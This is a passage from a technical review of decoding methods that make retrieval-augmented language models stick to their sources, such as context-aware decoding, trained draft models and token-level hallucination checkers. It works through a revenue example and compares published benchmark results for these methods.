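CAD measures how much the source influences a token, not whether the source supports the resulting claim. In the same example, suppose that "2400", the figure for 2021, scores 2.2 with the source and 0 without. Its adjusted logit is 3.3, so CAD increases its lead over the correct "3100" from 0.2 to 0.3. The source makes both numbers more likely, and comparing the predictions with and without it doesn't show which year each number belongs to.

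An error in the source gets the same boost. In Huang's example, a passage misdates an event. Removing the passage may lower the probability of the wrong date more than that of any other token, so the contrast favours the error.

The contrast also helps little where the source lacks the relevant information. After "Revenue rose in 2022 because of", the example source favours no particular cause, so "strong exports" gets about the same score in both runs and remains as likely as before relative to other causes. CAD could still help one step earlier, by favouring a different continuation over "because". Unlike methods that look for the source's own words, CAD can also favour a figure that the source implies but doesn't state. If the model can work out the growth rate internally, the source will make "29.2" more likely, and CAD will amplify that increase.

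The most awkward case for CAD is when the source and the model's memory agree. Suppose the right figure is "3100", which scores 3.0 both with and without the source, while "2400" scores 2.0 with the source and 0 without. Ordinary decoding picks "3100". With $a = 1$, CAD gives "3100" a score of 2 × 3.0 − 3.0 = 3.0 and "2400" a score of 2 × 2.0 − 0 = 4.0, so it picks the wrong figure because it subtracts the high score that "3100" gets without the source.

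There is therefore no general reason for CAD's ratio to match $h$, the chance that the text ends up supported.

### Varying the strength

A fixed $a$ applies the same correction whether source and memory clash or agree. AdaCAD recalculates $a$ at every token from the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions. For distributions $p$ and $q$ with average $m$, this is

$$JS(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w p(w)\log_2\frac{p(w)}{m(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w q(w)\log_2\frac{q(w)}{m(w)}$$

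The divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. In the first example, with 3100 and 2900 as the only candidates, 3100 has a probability of 38 per cent with the source and 5 per cent without it, so the divergence is 0.13. With $a$ set to 0.13, 2900 remains more probable, so the model would still write it. AdaCAD adjusts the predictions less where they agree, but it can also adjust them too little where they partly conflict.

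Two other versions use different signals. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes COIECD as applying separate rules to conflicting and non-conflicting tokens. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) describes CoCoA as adding "confidence signals", such as how much more likely the most likely token is than the second most likely.

*Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) compared CAD and AdaCAD on six models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. On two benchmarks whose passages contradict what the models learned in training, CAD raised the average score by 7.8 points and AdaCAD by 3.2. On three benchmarks with ordinary passages, CAD lowered the average score by 2.1 points and AdaCAD left it almost unchanged. Doubling CAD's strength increased the loss on the ordinary passages to 7.7 points. Even at the original strength, CAD gave wrong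 answers to 7.1 per cent of the questions about these passages that ordinary sampling had answered correctly.

On these figures, CAD gives a net gain only if more than about a fifth of requests involve a conflict (7.8 × 0.21 ≈ 2.1 × 0.79). Few applications are likely to have that many. The conflicts in such tests are also artificial, and how they are written affects the results. Huang describes work in which researchers wrote a coherent account contradicting the model's memory instead of swapping a name. Models readily accepted that account when given no other. CAD may therefore be less necessary for genuine documents that report new facts than NQ-Swap suggests.

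All of these methods still have to pick some answer when neither source nor memory is any use. Contrastive decoding with abstention adds a run whose prompt asks the model to decline. Huang gives the combined logits as

$$z = w_p z_p + w_c z_c + (1 - w_p - w_c)\,z_a$$

where $z_p$ comes from memory alone, $z_c$ from the prompt with the source, and $z_a$ from the prompt that asks for an abstention. The method estimates the weights $w_p$ and $w_c$ by comparing the model's confidence on each prompt with its confidence on an empty one. If they came to 0.1 and 0.2, the abstaining run would have a weight of 0.7 and the model would probably decline. But if the source is silent and the model is confident from memory, $w_p$ is large and the model gives an unsupported answer anyway.

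### Changing what is compared

Removing the source from a prompt also means removing any instruction to use it, such as "answer using the passage". To measure the two effects separately, Lee and colleagues replaced the passage with one from another question, then restored it and changed the instruction to "ignore the passage". Across the six models, changing the passage lowered the log-probability of the model's answers by a median of 22 times as much as changing the instruction did. The instruction mattered mainly when the passage disagreed with the model's memory. When they agreed, the effect of changing the instruction was 59 per cent smaller, while the effect of changing the passage was 31 per cent smaller.

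The method therefore contrasts the full prompt with both altered prompts and gives the instruction twice the weight of the passage. This gained 7.2 points on contradicting passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones. It turned 3.7 per cent of right answers into wrong ones, about half as many as CAD. When the passage did not contain the answer and the instructions asked for "unknown" in such cases, the share of correct refusals rose from 44.1 to 50.0 per cent. The method needs three runs per token instead of two. Other contrastive methods keep the whole prompt and get the second prediction by disabling attention heads or reading from an earlier layer.

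Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Decoding*, remove the question instead of the source. Their second run contains only the source and the prefix, so it predicts how a text based on the source would continue. They then look for the distribution that is closest to both predictions, measuring distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence with an adjustable weight on the second. The solution is a weighted geometric average:

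$$q(w) \propto p_{\text{full}}(w)^{1-\eta}\; p_{\text{source}}(w)^{\eta}$$

Suppose the full prompt gives 3100 a probability of 40 per cent and 2900 a probability of 60 per cent, while the source-only run gives them 90 and 10 per cent. With $\eta = 0.5$, the products are √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.60 and √(0.6 × 0.1) = 0.24, so 3100 gets 71 per cent after normalising. Unlike CAD, this method does not penalise a token for being likely without the source. A correct answer that the model learned in training stays the most likely as long as the source-only run also favours it.

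Shihab and colleagues increase $\eta$ when the two predictions diverge and reduce it when the search component's confidence in its results is low. In one biography, $\eta$ was 0.08 for the word "was" and 0.66 for a year of birth. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions from retrieved passages, their method raised the share of supported answers from 62.1 to 74.8 per cent, compared with 65.4 for CAD and 69.8 for CoCoA. Generating each token took 25 milliseconds instead of 12.5.

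An ablation gives some evidence for Shihab and colleagues' choice of second run. Replacing it with a question-only run, which is closer to CAD, lowered a separate factuality score from 84.5 to 76.5. But without the question, the source-only run depends on the prefix to indicate which fact the answer needs. The prefix "In 2022 revenue was" makes this clear, but after "The figure was", nothing in the run's input favors 3100 over 2400. They acknowledge that this run becomes ambiguous when the documents describe several entities, and that the method can faithfully reproduce errors in the search results.

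The simplest approach is to raise the score of any token that occurs in the source. Zhang, Ye and colleagues call this context-fidelity boosting and test three versions:

- The static version adds the same amount to every source token.
- The context-aware version sets that amount from the divergence between the predictions with and without the source, which it calculates once, before writing starts.
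- The token-aware version gives more of the boost to tokens that receive more attention or whose embeddings are closer to those of the source.

In the running example, the static version raises 3100 and 2400 equally. This helps both against the remembered 2900 but does not separate them.

Llama3-8B's short news summaries scored 66.9 on a consistency measure with context-aware boosting and 45.8 with CAD. But on NQ-Swap the same model reached only 35 per cent accuracy with any version of boosting, compared with 58 for CAD and 87 for AdaCAD. A modest boost to the source's tokens may not overcome a model's strong memory of a wrong answer, whereas a contrast subtracts that memory directly. In the same tests COIECD scored just 6 per cent on NQ-Swap, but Lee and colleagues found it only 1.1 points behind their own method on average across conflicting and ordinary passages. Differences that large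 between studies suggest that settings and answer formats matter as much as the decoding rule.

### Leaving right answers alone

Tao and Agrawal give a name to the damage that a source can do to an answer the model already had right: neutral regression. Their method, No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding (NWCAD), keeps the two runs but mostly chooses between them instead of mixing them. At each token it applies two gates:

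1. If the two predictions differ little (a divergence of at most 0.3) and the run without the source is confident (its top token leads by at least 30 percentage points), use the logits from the run without the source.
2. Otherwise, if the top token in the run with the source leads by at least 5 points, use the logits from that run. If not, fall back on a contrastive method, by default CoCoA.

When the first gate applies and the program always takes the most likely token, the next token is the one the model would have written without the source. CAD can change this token because it alters the logits at every step where the predictions with and without the source differ at all.

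To test this, Tao and Agrawal built three sets of 300 questions. In the first set, the model answers correctly without the source, and the source restates the answer. In the second, the model also answers correctly without the source, but the source is a distractor with a plausible wrong detail, such as a nearby year. In the third, the model answers correctly only with the source. Average accuracy over the three sets was as follows.

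| Model | CAD | AdaCAD | CoCoA | NWCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6 | 71.7 | 58.1 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 34.2 | 71.6 | 57.1 | 80.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 55.2 | 79.6 | 67.2 | 88.7 |

These sets suit a method that switches between runs. By construction, the run without the source scores 100 per cent on the first two sets and the run with it scores 100 per cent on the third, so a method that always chose the right run would score 100 per cent on all three. Tao and Agrawal also chose the thresholds using the Llama-3.1-8B versions of the same sets. With the first gate alone, increasing the divergence threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 raised accuracy on distractors from 88 to 94 per cent but cut it on helpful sources from 83 to 45 per cent.

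A broader test used ten question sets without this selection. Tao and Agrawal scored the answers by exact match with the reference answer and by asking GPT-4o-mini whether the meaning was right. Averaging their scores over the ten sets gives a much smaller effect on the second measure.

| Model | Scoring | Ordinary decoding with source | CAD | NWCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Exact match | 45.9 | 44.0 | 59.4 |
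| | Meaning | 73.4 | 65.7 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Exact match | 47.9 | 41.0 | 62.4 |
| | Meaning | 74.7 | 61.2 | 78.6 |
| Ministral-3-8B | Exact match | 45.8 | 45.9 | 56.2 |
| | Meaning | 75.3 | 70.4 | 76.5 |

When answers are scored by meaning instead of exact match, NWCAD's lead over ordinary decoding shrinks from 10–14 points to 1–4, so ordinary decoding must often have given the right answer in a form that exact match rejected. Under meaning-based scoring, CAD is well below ordinary decoding on all three models. The exact-match figures need some caution because the published tables give NWCAD's score on the distractor questions with Llama-3.1-8B as 66 per cent in one place and about 30 in others.

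Lee and colleagues' comparison supports the same conclusion. Their method scored on average 4.0 points higher than ordinary sampling and 3.8 points higher than NWCAD, so NWCAD performed about as well as ordinary sampling.

NWCAD fell back on contrastive mixing for only 1 to 2 per cent of tokens, and removing this fallback changed accuracy by at most one point on subsets of 100 questions each. For nearly every token, it was enough to choose either the run with the source or the run without it. This weakens the idea behind CAD that blending the two runs provides something neither has alone.

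However, NWCAD aims for correct answers, sometimes at the expense of faithfulness to the source. One distractor passage says the states took until 1780 to ratify the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, and put the new government into operation. The reference answer is 1 March 1781. A careful reader of the passage would answer 1780, but the test counts that as an error and rewards the model for giving the date it learned in training. This scoring makes sense for unreliable search results, but not when the user has asked what the document says.

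### Training a second model

A system can also train a second model to follow the source closely, instead of running one model with and without the source. *Guaranteeing Knowledge Integration with Joint Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes GuarantRAG, which starts with two drafts. The original model writes one from memory, and a trained copy writes the other from the retrieved documents. The copy learns by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one. The documents are the preferred text, and the draft from memory is the rejected one, even when it is correct.

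The original model then writes the final answer. At each token, the program finds the piece of the document-based draft that most resembles the sentence in progress and adds that piece's vector to the model's hidden state. With Qwen3-8B on five question-answering sets, the rate of unsupported claims fell from 32.6 per cent for standard retrieval to 15.7 per cent, and average accuracy rose from 60.0 to 73.0. But resemblance is weak evidence that the source supports a claim, since a sentence like "Revenue fell to 2400 million in 2022" closely resembles the source sentence that contradicts it.

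*SFAD* (Chen, Wang and Hu, 2026) builds on speculative decoding, a standard way of speeding up large models. A small draft model proposes tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them in a way that leaves its own output distribution unchanged. This saves time because the large model can check several proposed tokens in one forward pass. Chen and colleagues train the draft model to be faithful and use its choice when the two models disagree. Both models receive the source, so SFAD compares two models instead of two prompts.

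The draft model is Qwen3-1.7B, and the large one is Qwen3-14B. Chen and colleagues trained the draft model by DPO on about 36,000 examples. For half of these, they split faithful answers into single facts and corrupted one by swapping a name, changing a number or reversing a relation. For example, a footballer who had graduated from Keio University became a graduate of Vitesse Arnhem, a club mentioned in the same article. CAD cannot detect this kind of mistake, because the wrong name also comes from the source.

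At each token, SFAD calculates a disagreement score:

$$F = JS(p_{\text{large}}, p_{\text{draft}}) \times \left(1 - \frac{H(p_{\text{draft}})}{\log |V|}\right)^{2}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the draft model's prediction, which is 0 when the model assigns all probability to one token, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The score is high only if the models' predictions diverge and the draft model's certainty is high. In one of the paper's examples, a divergence of 0.89 and a certainty of 0.97 give a score of 0.86, above the threshold of 0.5. Elsewhere in the same text, divergences of 0.52 to 0.58 occur with certainties of about 0.3, and SFAD does not intervene.

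Above the threshold, SFAD corrects the large model's logits in one direction only:

$$u^{*}_w = u^{\text{large}}_w + \lambda \max\left(0,\; u^{\text{draft}}_w - u^{\text{large}}_w\right)$$

The factor $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the disagreement. Suppose the large model gives 3100 a logit of 2.0 and 2900 a logit of 2.5, the draft model gives them 4.0 and 1.0, and $\lambda$ is 0.8. Then 3100 rises to 2.0 + 0.8 × 2.0 = 3.6, while 2900 stays at 2.5. Only tokens that are plausible under the draft model can gain. The rule compares raw logits from different models, which is odd because adding 5 to every draft logit would leave the draft model's probabilities unchanged but would make the corrections larger and extend them to more tokens.

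The main results on Qwen3-14B are below, with time relative to ordinary decoding.

| Method | Time | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 1.00 | 53.87 | 78.21 | 41.77 |
| CAD | 2.00 | 41.43 | 71.29 | 39.51 |
| AdaCAD | 2.15 | 82.11 | 77.39 | 45.63 |
| COIECD | 2.40 | 83.07 | 76.29 | 45.63 |
| SFAD | 0.82 | 85.12 | 86.39 | 52.19 |

CAD does worse than ordinary decoding on all three sets and takes twice as long. TriviaQA asks general-knowledge questions, on which source and memory probably often agree, so the 12-point loss there is consistent with neutral regression. Chen and colleagues don't state what strength they used, and a lower one might have done less harm. But CAD raised a consistency score for summaries of one set of news articles from 72.9 to 84.3, while SFAD scored 87.4.

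SFAD is the only method in the table that is faster than ordinary decoding. Its relative time of 0.82 makes it about 1.2 times as fast. The paper's headline figure of 2.48 times comes from a separate test on 200 examples.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from training the draft model, but on TriviaQA it may be very little. SFAD gained 31 points over ordinary decoding, while AdaCAD gained 28 and COIECD 29 without any training. The AdaCAD and COIECD gains are surprising, because in Lee and colleagues' comparison AdaCAD gained only 3.2 points on contradicting passages and almost nothing on ordinary ones. Ordinary decoding may have scored low on TriviaQA partly because of the form of its answers.

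Training may have had more effect on the results for the other sets. On PopQA, AdaCAD and COIECD scored slightly below ordinary decoding, while SFAD gained 8 points. On CLAPNQ, which has questions with long answers, the faithfulness score rose from 59.7 to 90.9 with SFAD but only to 62.4 with AdaCAD. SFAD raised the score less when Llama-3.1-8B was the large model, from 57.9 to 68.5.

The correction rule matters as well as the draft model's training. Chen and colleagues kept the trained draft model and tried other ways of combining the logits. Adding the two sets gave 78.4 per cent on PopQA, no better than ordinary decoding, while a weighted average gave 81.4 and the one-sided rule 86.4.

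The comparison between SFAD and standard speculative decoding does not show how much training the draft model contributes. On 200 examples where source and memory conflict, the standard method with an untrained draft model had a faithfulness score of 38.5, and SFAD had 85.2. But standard speculative decoding reproduces the large model's own distribution whatever the draft model proposes, so its low score reflects the large model rather than the draft model's lack of training. The 200 examples also come from the same collection as a third of the training data.

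Two further tests would separate the effect of training the draft model from the effect of the decoding rule. One would run SFAD's correction with an untrained Qwen3-1.7B, and the other would have the trained draft model answer the questions alone. If the draft model did as well alone as the two models did together, the improvement would come from training, and the decoding rule would mainly pass it on to the larger model. Chen and colleagues report neither test on the question-answering sets.

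## Decoding experiments: a separate checker that scores candidate tokens

A separate checker scores candidate tokens using both the source and the unfinished answer. It might detect that "In 2022 revenue was 2400" uses the figure for 2021. Comparing predictions with and without the source cannot catch this error, because it doesn't show which year a figure belongs to. The decoding loop can then lower the probability of the tokens the checker flags. This leaves the generating model unchanged, but the checker has to score incomplete sentences.

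### Ranking drafts and looking ahead

Early methods avoided that problem by scoring only complete text. In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) started from beam search, which extends several partial outputs (beams) at each step and keeps the most probable results. With ten beams, it produces ten summaries and normally returns the most probable one. They instead returned the one with the best faithfulness score, because adding beams had barely improved the most probable summary, even though more faithful summaries were appearing lower in the ranking.

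The results depend heavily on which score is used. On XSum, a set of news articles with very short summaries, ranking by a metric called FactCC raised the FactCC score from 23.0 to 41.9 but hardly changed two other faithfulness metrics. Wan and colleagues therefore combined four metrics, using weights fitted to human judgements.

Their second method, lookahead, works during generation:

1. Take the five most probable next tokens.
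2. For each one, let the model finish the summary, always choosing the likeliest token.
3. Score the finished summary against the source.
4. Add that score to the log-probability of the prefix, keep the best prefixes and throw the drafted endings away.

For source $c$, prefix $s$ and candidate token $w$, the total is

$$f(w) = \log P(sw \mid c) + \lambda\, g(\text{completed summary}, c)$$

where $g$ is the faithfulness metric and $\lambda$ its weight. In effect this estimates $h$, the chance of a supported ending, from a single continuation.

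Human raters judged 200 XSum summaries from each method. They found no factual errors in 43.5 per cent of the summaries produced with beam search, 49.5 per cent with ranking and 56.5 per cent with lookahead. On CNN/DailyMail, another news collection, 98 per cent of the beam search summaries already had no factual errors, so neither method could add much. Lookahead took 3.00 seconds per summary, against 0.77 for ranking and 0.39 for greedy decoding. Training a fresh copy of the model on lookahead's summaries cut the time to 0.49 seconds and kept a little over half of the improvement on one error measure.

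Wan and colleagues also tried scoring the partial summary directly, without drafting an ending. This had no effect on CNN/DailyMail. On XSum it cut the same error measure from 65.4 to 64.1, while full lookahead cut it to 60.5. The metrics had been built for whole summaries and worked poorly on partial ones.

### Similarity as a cheaper substitute

A program can avoid both the drafts and the checker by rewarding tokens that resemble the source. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fidelity-Enriched Contrastive Search* (FECS), score each of the four most probable tokens as

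$$(1-\alpha-\beta)\,p(w) \;-\; \alpha \max_{i \in \text{prefix}} \text{sim}(w, i) \;+\; \beta \max_{j \in \text{source}} \text{sim}(w, j)$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity between two tokens' hidden states, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.3. The second term discourages repetition and comes from an earlier method called contrastive search (which, despite its name, does not compare two runs). The third term is new.

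Suppose the model gives 2900 a probability of 0.6 and 3100 a probability of 0.4. Both have a similarity of 0.2 to the prefix, but their best matches in the source score 0.5 and 0.9. The total is 0.24 − 0.06 + 0.15 = 0.33 for 2900 and 0.16 − 0.06 + 0.27 = 0.37 for 3100, so 3100 scores higher. But 2400 would get much the same reward as 3100, as it does in context-fidelity boosting, Zhang and colleagues' later method.

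When a 6.7-billion-parameter model summarized news articles, FECS scored 52.0 on an automatic measure of faithfulness, compared with 40.8 for contrastive search and 42.5 for greedy decoding. Weakening the repetition penalty alone never raised the score above 42.5, so the gain comes from the source term. Each summary took 8.2 seconds, compared with 2.4 for greedy decoding. In a small human comparison of 60 pairs, FECS received more than twice as many votes as contrastive search.

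One example shows how a penalty on repetition can cause unsupported claims. The source article described a teenage footballer's trial with West Ham. Contrastive search, which penalizes repetition, had already written "West Ham", so it put the trial "at Upton Park", the club's stadium at the time. The article did not say the trial took place there. FECS wrote "West Ham" again.

### LettucePrevent and its number rule

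*LettucePrevent* (Beccard, 2026), released in July 2026, puts a checker directly into the decoding loop. At each step the program

1. takes the most probable candidate tokens,
2. has the checker score each of them, given the source and the prefix,
3. subtracts a large penalty from the logits of those it flags, and
4. samples the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

To save time, the program skips the check when the model gives a token a probability above a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.9 and the model gives "2900" a probability of 0.95 from memory, the program accepts "2900" without checking it. Setting the threshold to 1 makes the program check every token.

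The simplest checker is a rule that rejects any number that doesn't appear in the source. Beccard tested it on 942 summarisation prompts from RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs in which people have marked the unsupported passages.

| Model | Unsupported numbers in digits, before | After | Change | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68 | 23 | −66% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 157 | 22 | −86% | 9% |
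| Llama-2-7B | 71 | 25 | −65% | 6% |

These counts include only numbers that the rule covers, so they leave out numbers that models write as words. With those included, Beccard's thesis, *Real-time Prevention of Factual Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), reports reductions of 52 to 65 per cent.

The rule should have left no unsupported digits, but more than twenty remained in each model's output. Beccard thinks beam search is the most likely cause. The program keeps four drafts at once, and a token whose score is lowered in one draft can reappear through another. Skipped steps would also let unsupported digits through in any run with a threshold below 1.

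More seriously, the rule cannot do arithmetic. In the revenue example, it blocks the correct statements "Revenue grew by 700 million" and "Revenue grew by 29.2 per cent", but allows "Revenue grew by 3100 million" and "Revenue was 2400 million in 2022" because those figures are in the source. If the model has already written "Revenue grew by", the rule may make it choose a wrong number instead of the right one. Beccard recommends the rule for extracting facts and not for calculation.

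### A trained checker for the same loop

For claims other than numbers, LettucePrevent uses a small neural network of 68 million parameters, trained to mark unsupported tokens. Most existing checkers of this type are bidirectional, meaning they classify each token using the words on both sides of it. They are trained on complete answers, so they learn to classify "2400" in "Revenue was 2400 million in 2022" partly from the year that follows. During decoding, the language model has not yet generated the year, so the checker has to classify "2400" from a partial answer, a kind of input that was not in its training data.

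A causal checker reads only from left to right, as the generator does, so its score at each position doesn't depend on the text that follows. One training pass over a full answer therefore trains it on every prefix. It can also store its encoding of the source and prefix and process only the new token at each step, whereas a bidirectional model has to re-encode everything.

The usual measure of a checker's accuracy is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged tokens that are unsupported) and recall $R$ (the share of unsupported tokens that it flags) as $2PR/(P+R)$. On unfinished answers to 450 RAGTruth prompts, the causal checker scored 0.39. LettuceDetect, an established bidirectional checker, scored 0.36, and a checker the same size as the causal one but made for finished answers scored 0.29.

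The causal design helps, but the checker is still weak. Its recall was at most 44 per cent, and its precision was about 35 per cent if the recall and F1 figures come from the same setting. At those rates, it would catch about 9 of 20 unsupported tokens in an answer and wrongly flag about 17 supported ones. Each false alarm blocks a word the model had good reason to use and may lead to odd phrasing or a new mistake.

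The effect on the generated answers was mixed.

| Model | Skip threshold | Unsupported spans, before | After | Change | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.99 | 1,808 | 1,741 | −3.7% | 102% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.80 | 2,232 | 2,269 | +1.7% | 144% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.00 | 2,837 | 2,082 | −26.6% | 742% |

Only the change for Llama-2-7B was statistically significant. It added 72 seconds per answer on average, and one answer took 251 seconds.

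### Training on unfinished sentences

Beccard says one obstacle is the lack of suitable labels. RAGTruth's annotators marked finished answers, and a word may count as unsupported only because of what came after it. He knew of no dataset of retrieval-based answers with labels for prefixes. However, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues had already found a way to derive such labels from RAGTruth's summaries in *PrefixNLI* (2025).

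They count a prefix as supported if some sensible completion of it would follow from the source. This resembles the process verifier, but requiring a sensible completion rules out continuations that merely retract an error. For each sentence, they find the first passage that annotators marked as unsupported. They label prefixes that end before this passage as supported and prefixes that include all of it as unsupported. If an annotator had marked "fell to 2400 million" in the revenue example, "Revenue" would be a supported prefix and "Revenue fell to 2400 million" an unsupported one. They would leave out "Revenue fell to" because the labels do not show where within the passage the error begins.

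A causal checker with one billion parameters scored an F1 of 27.5 per cent on about 211,000 of these prefixes after ordinary training on complete text. Further training on prefixes raised the score to 47.6 per cent. In the first third of a sentence, it rose from 4.9 to 27.0 per cent.

In the decoding loop, the program computes the checker's probability $p$ that the prefix is still supported after each candidate token. Whenever $p$ is below 0.5, it changes the token's logit:

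$$u_w \leftarrow u_w + 5\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose 2900 has a logit of 2.5 and 3100 a logit of 2.0, and the checker scores them 0.3 and 0.8. The logit for 2900 falls by 4.2 to −1.7 while the logit for 3100 stays at 2.0, so 3100 gets about 98 per cent of the probability shared by the two tokens. Harary and colleagues chose to leave well-supported tokens unchanged because rewarding them in early tests made the summaries visibly worse.

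They measured the results with a different 7-billion-parameter checker, which estimated the share of sentences in each summary that the source supported. The scores on XSum, with Llama models as generators, were as follows.

| Generator | Ordinary decoding | With the whole-sentence checker | With the prefix checker | Time with the prefix checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 66.7 | 72.4 | 74.8 | 2.8× |
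| 3B | 76.2 | 79.2 | 82.4 | 1.8× |
| 8B | 81.5 | 79.7 | 87.0 | 1.4× |

The two checkers are the same network before and after training on prefixes, so the comparison isolates the effect of that training. With the strongest generator, the whole-sentence checker made the results worse overall. The prefix checker also beat lookahead, which scored 70.9 with the smallest generator and took 114 seconds per summary instead of 4.8. Harary and colleagues suggest that lookahead gives a sound prefix a low score because of errors in the ending it drafts. The forecast is also too pessimistic, because the program would have further chances to avoid those errors.

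These gains are more convincing than LettucePrevent's, since they appear in every model tested and GPT-4.1's ratings of the Llama summaries also rose. But in one of the paper's showcase examples, guidance probably replaced an acceptable description of a footballer with a wrong one. A news item says that the goalkeeper Lenny Pidgeley "had been playing" for Leatherhead and could soon make his debut for "Rovers", the club it had earlier called Forest Green. The ordinary summary said that he now plays for Forest Green, which Harary and colleagues count as an error. The guided summary left that out and called him a "Leatherhead player".

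Their error analysis is consistent with this. Of 30 supported prefixes that the checker wrongly rejected, 13 required some inference and only 4 were too short or ambiguous to judge. A checker like this may therefore penalise "29.2 per cent" for much the same reason as the number rule, though less rigidly. The small share of ambiguous cases probably understates the problem of unfinished text, because the test excludes prefixes that stop in the middle of an error.

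### Tokenizers, thresholds and time

Beccard attributes the failure on Qwen and Mistral mainly to their tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. His checker was trained on text split the way Llama 3.1 splits it. Another model might propose "31" followed by "00" where Llama 3.1 would use "310" followed by "0", so the checker has to score fragments that were rare in its training data. On this account, Llama-2-7B improved because its tokens match the ones the checker was trained on.

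That explanation is doubtful. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 also have different tokenizers, with vocabularies of 32,000 and about 128,000 tokens. Harary and colleagues built their prefix checker on Llama 3.2, and it still helped OLMo models, which use a different tokenizer. It raised their XSum scores from 68.3 to 76.1 for the 1B version and from 85.2 to 87.5 for the 7B version.

The skip threshold is another possible explanation, because the program checked every token only for Llama-2-7B. But the thresholds were chosen in a preliminary sweep, so checking every token presumably would not have helped the other two models much either. Running all three models with the same threshold and number of beams would help separate these explanations.

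The LettucePrevent checker slowed generation far more than the prefix checker, although it is less than a tenth the size. Harary and colleagues' program encodes the source once, stores the result and checks several candidates in one batch. Without such storage, a checker has to process the source again at every step. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes a checker for use with the vLLM software for running models. It reports that one check takes about 125 milliseconds for a 4,000-token source and 365 milliseconds for 16,000 tokens. Repeating the shorter check for each of 300 output tokens would take over 37 seconds.

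### Who counts the errors

An automatic auditor, LettuceDetect, counted the unsupported spans in the LettucePrevent experiment. It found more errors in Llama-2-7B's answers than in Mistral-7B's, while RAGTruth's human labels show the opposite. Beccard acknowledges that the auditor may have caused this reversal. If so, it may have overcounted errors in Llama-2-7B, the only model that improved significantly. Some of the 755 spans that disappeared could have been phrases that LettuceDetect flagged but a careful reader would accept.

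The totals also look high, at 4.0 to 6.3 unsupported spans per answer before any intervention. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) reports that in RAGTruth, the chance that an unsupported span begins at any given word after supported text is 0.006, or about once in 170 words. At that rate, an answer would need nearly 700 words to contain four unsupported spans.

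Errors in the human labels may explain part of the gap. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that RAGTruth's annotators missed a substantial number of errors, and uses a more thorough re-annotation of 408 examples. Some apparent false alarms may therefore be real errors. But LettucePrevent's checker was also trained on RAGTruth, so it and the auditor may miss the same errors. The FactCC ranking showed that steering by one measure can improve that measure and little else. Human ratings of a few hundred answers from before and after the intervention would be more informative than another automatic count.

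### How accurate the checkers are

Better checkers would improve every method of this kind. The checkers published in 2026 do not yet look accurate enough to control the choice of each token, even though most have the advantage of seeing the finished text.

In *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, Yamada and Arase (2026) compared several hallucination detectors on RAGTruth. LettuceDetect reached an F1 of 64 per cent on answers to questions but only 45 on summaries, where it missed nearly two-thirds of the unsupported text. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained for the task scored 40 on answers and 48 on summaries.

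Yamada and Arase's own method hides each word of the answer and tries to recover it from the source. "3100" should be easy to restore in "revenue in 2022 was ___", while an invented cause should not. The method caught 83 per cent of the unsupported text in answers to questions, but most of the text it flagged was supported. In a manual check, it missed 12 of 71 invented words and 32 of 41 words that contradicted the source. A contradicting word often resembles something in the source, such as "2400" wrongly given as the revenue for 2022. A checker was supposed to handle such errors better than contrastive decoding does.

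Accuracy also depends heavily on the kind of source. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter successor to LettuceDetect for documents, program code and the output of software tools. It scored 69 per cent overall and 60 per cent on code, where an older LettuceDetect model scored 17 per cent. Most of the new test material contains errors inserted by a language model, which may be easier to find than natural ones.

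In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained checkers of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to find faulty steps in mathematical solutions. The checkers scored between 60 and 69 per cent on solutions known to contain errors. The reference labels came from GPT-5 and o3. The checkers had no source to compare the solutions with, so the results show what small checkers can learn about reasoning, not whether they can learn to judge if a source supports a claim.

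| Checker | What it judged | F1, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| *LettucePrevent*, 68M | Unfinished RAGTruth answers | 39 |
| Harary and colleagues, 1B | Prefixes of RAGTruth summaries | 48 |
| LettuceDetect, tested by Yamada and Arase | Finished RAGTruth answers; summaries | 64; 45 |
| Kovács and colleagues, 2B | Finished answers about code, tools and documents | 69 |
| Itkin | Finished RAGTruth outputs | 24 |
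| Min and colleagues, 8B | Finished mathematical solutions with errors | 64–69 |

The tests count different units (tokens, characters or prefixes), so small differences in the table mean little. Itkin's score is low largely because errors are rare. His checker gives a random unsupported word a higher score than a random supported one 84 per cent of the time, but only 5.6 per cent of the words are unsupported, so at the standard cut-off false alarms far outnumber correct flags.

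Unsupported words also come in runs. In RAGTruth, Itkin found that the word after an unsupported word is also unsupported 90 per cent of the time, and that the median run is five words long. His checker reads in both directions and uses clear evidence at one word to judge its neighbours. Every word it correctly flags in a run raises its F1 score. During generation, however, only an alarm at the start can prevent the run, and the later words that would reveal the error have not yet been written.

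## Decoding experiments: restricting output to the source's own words

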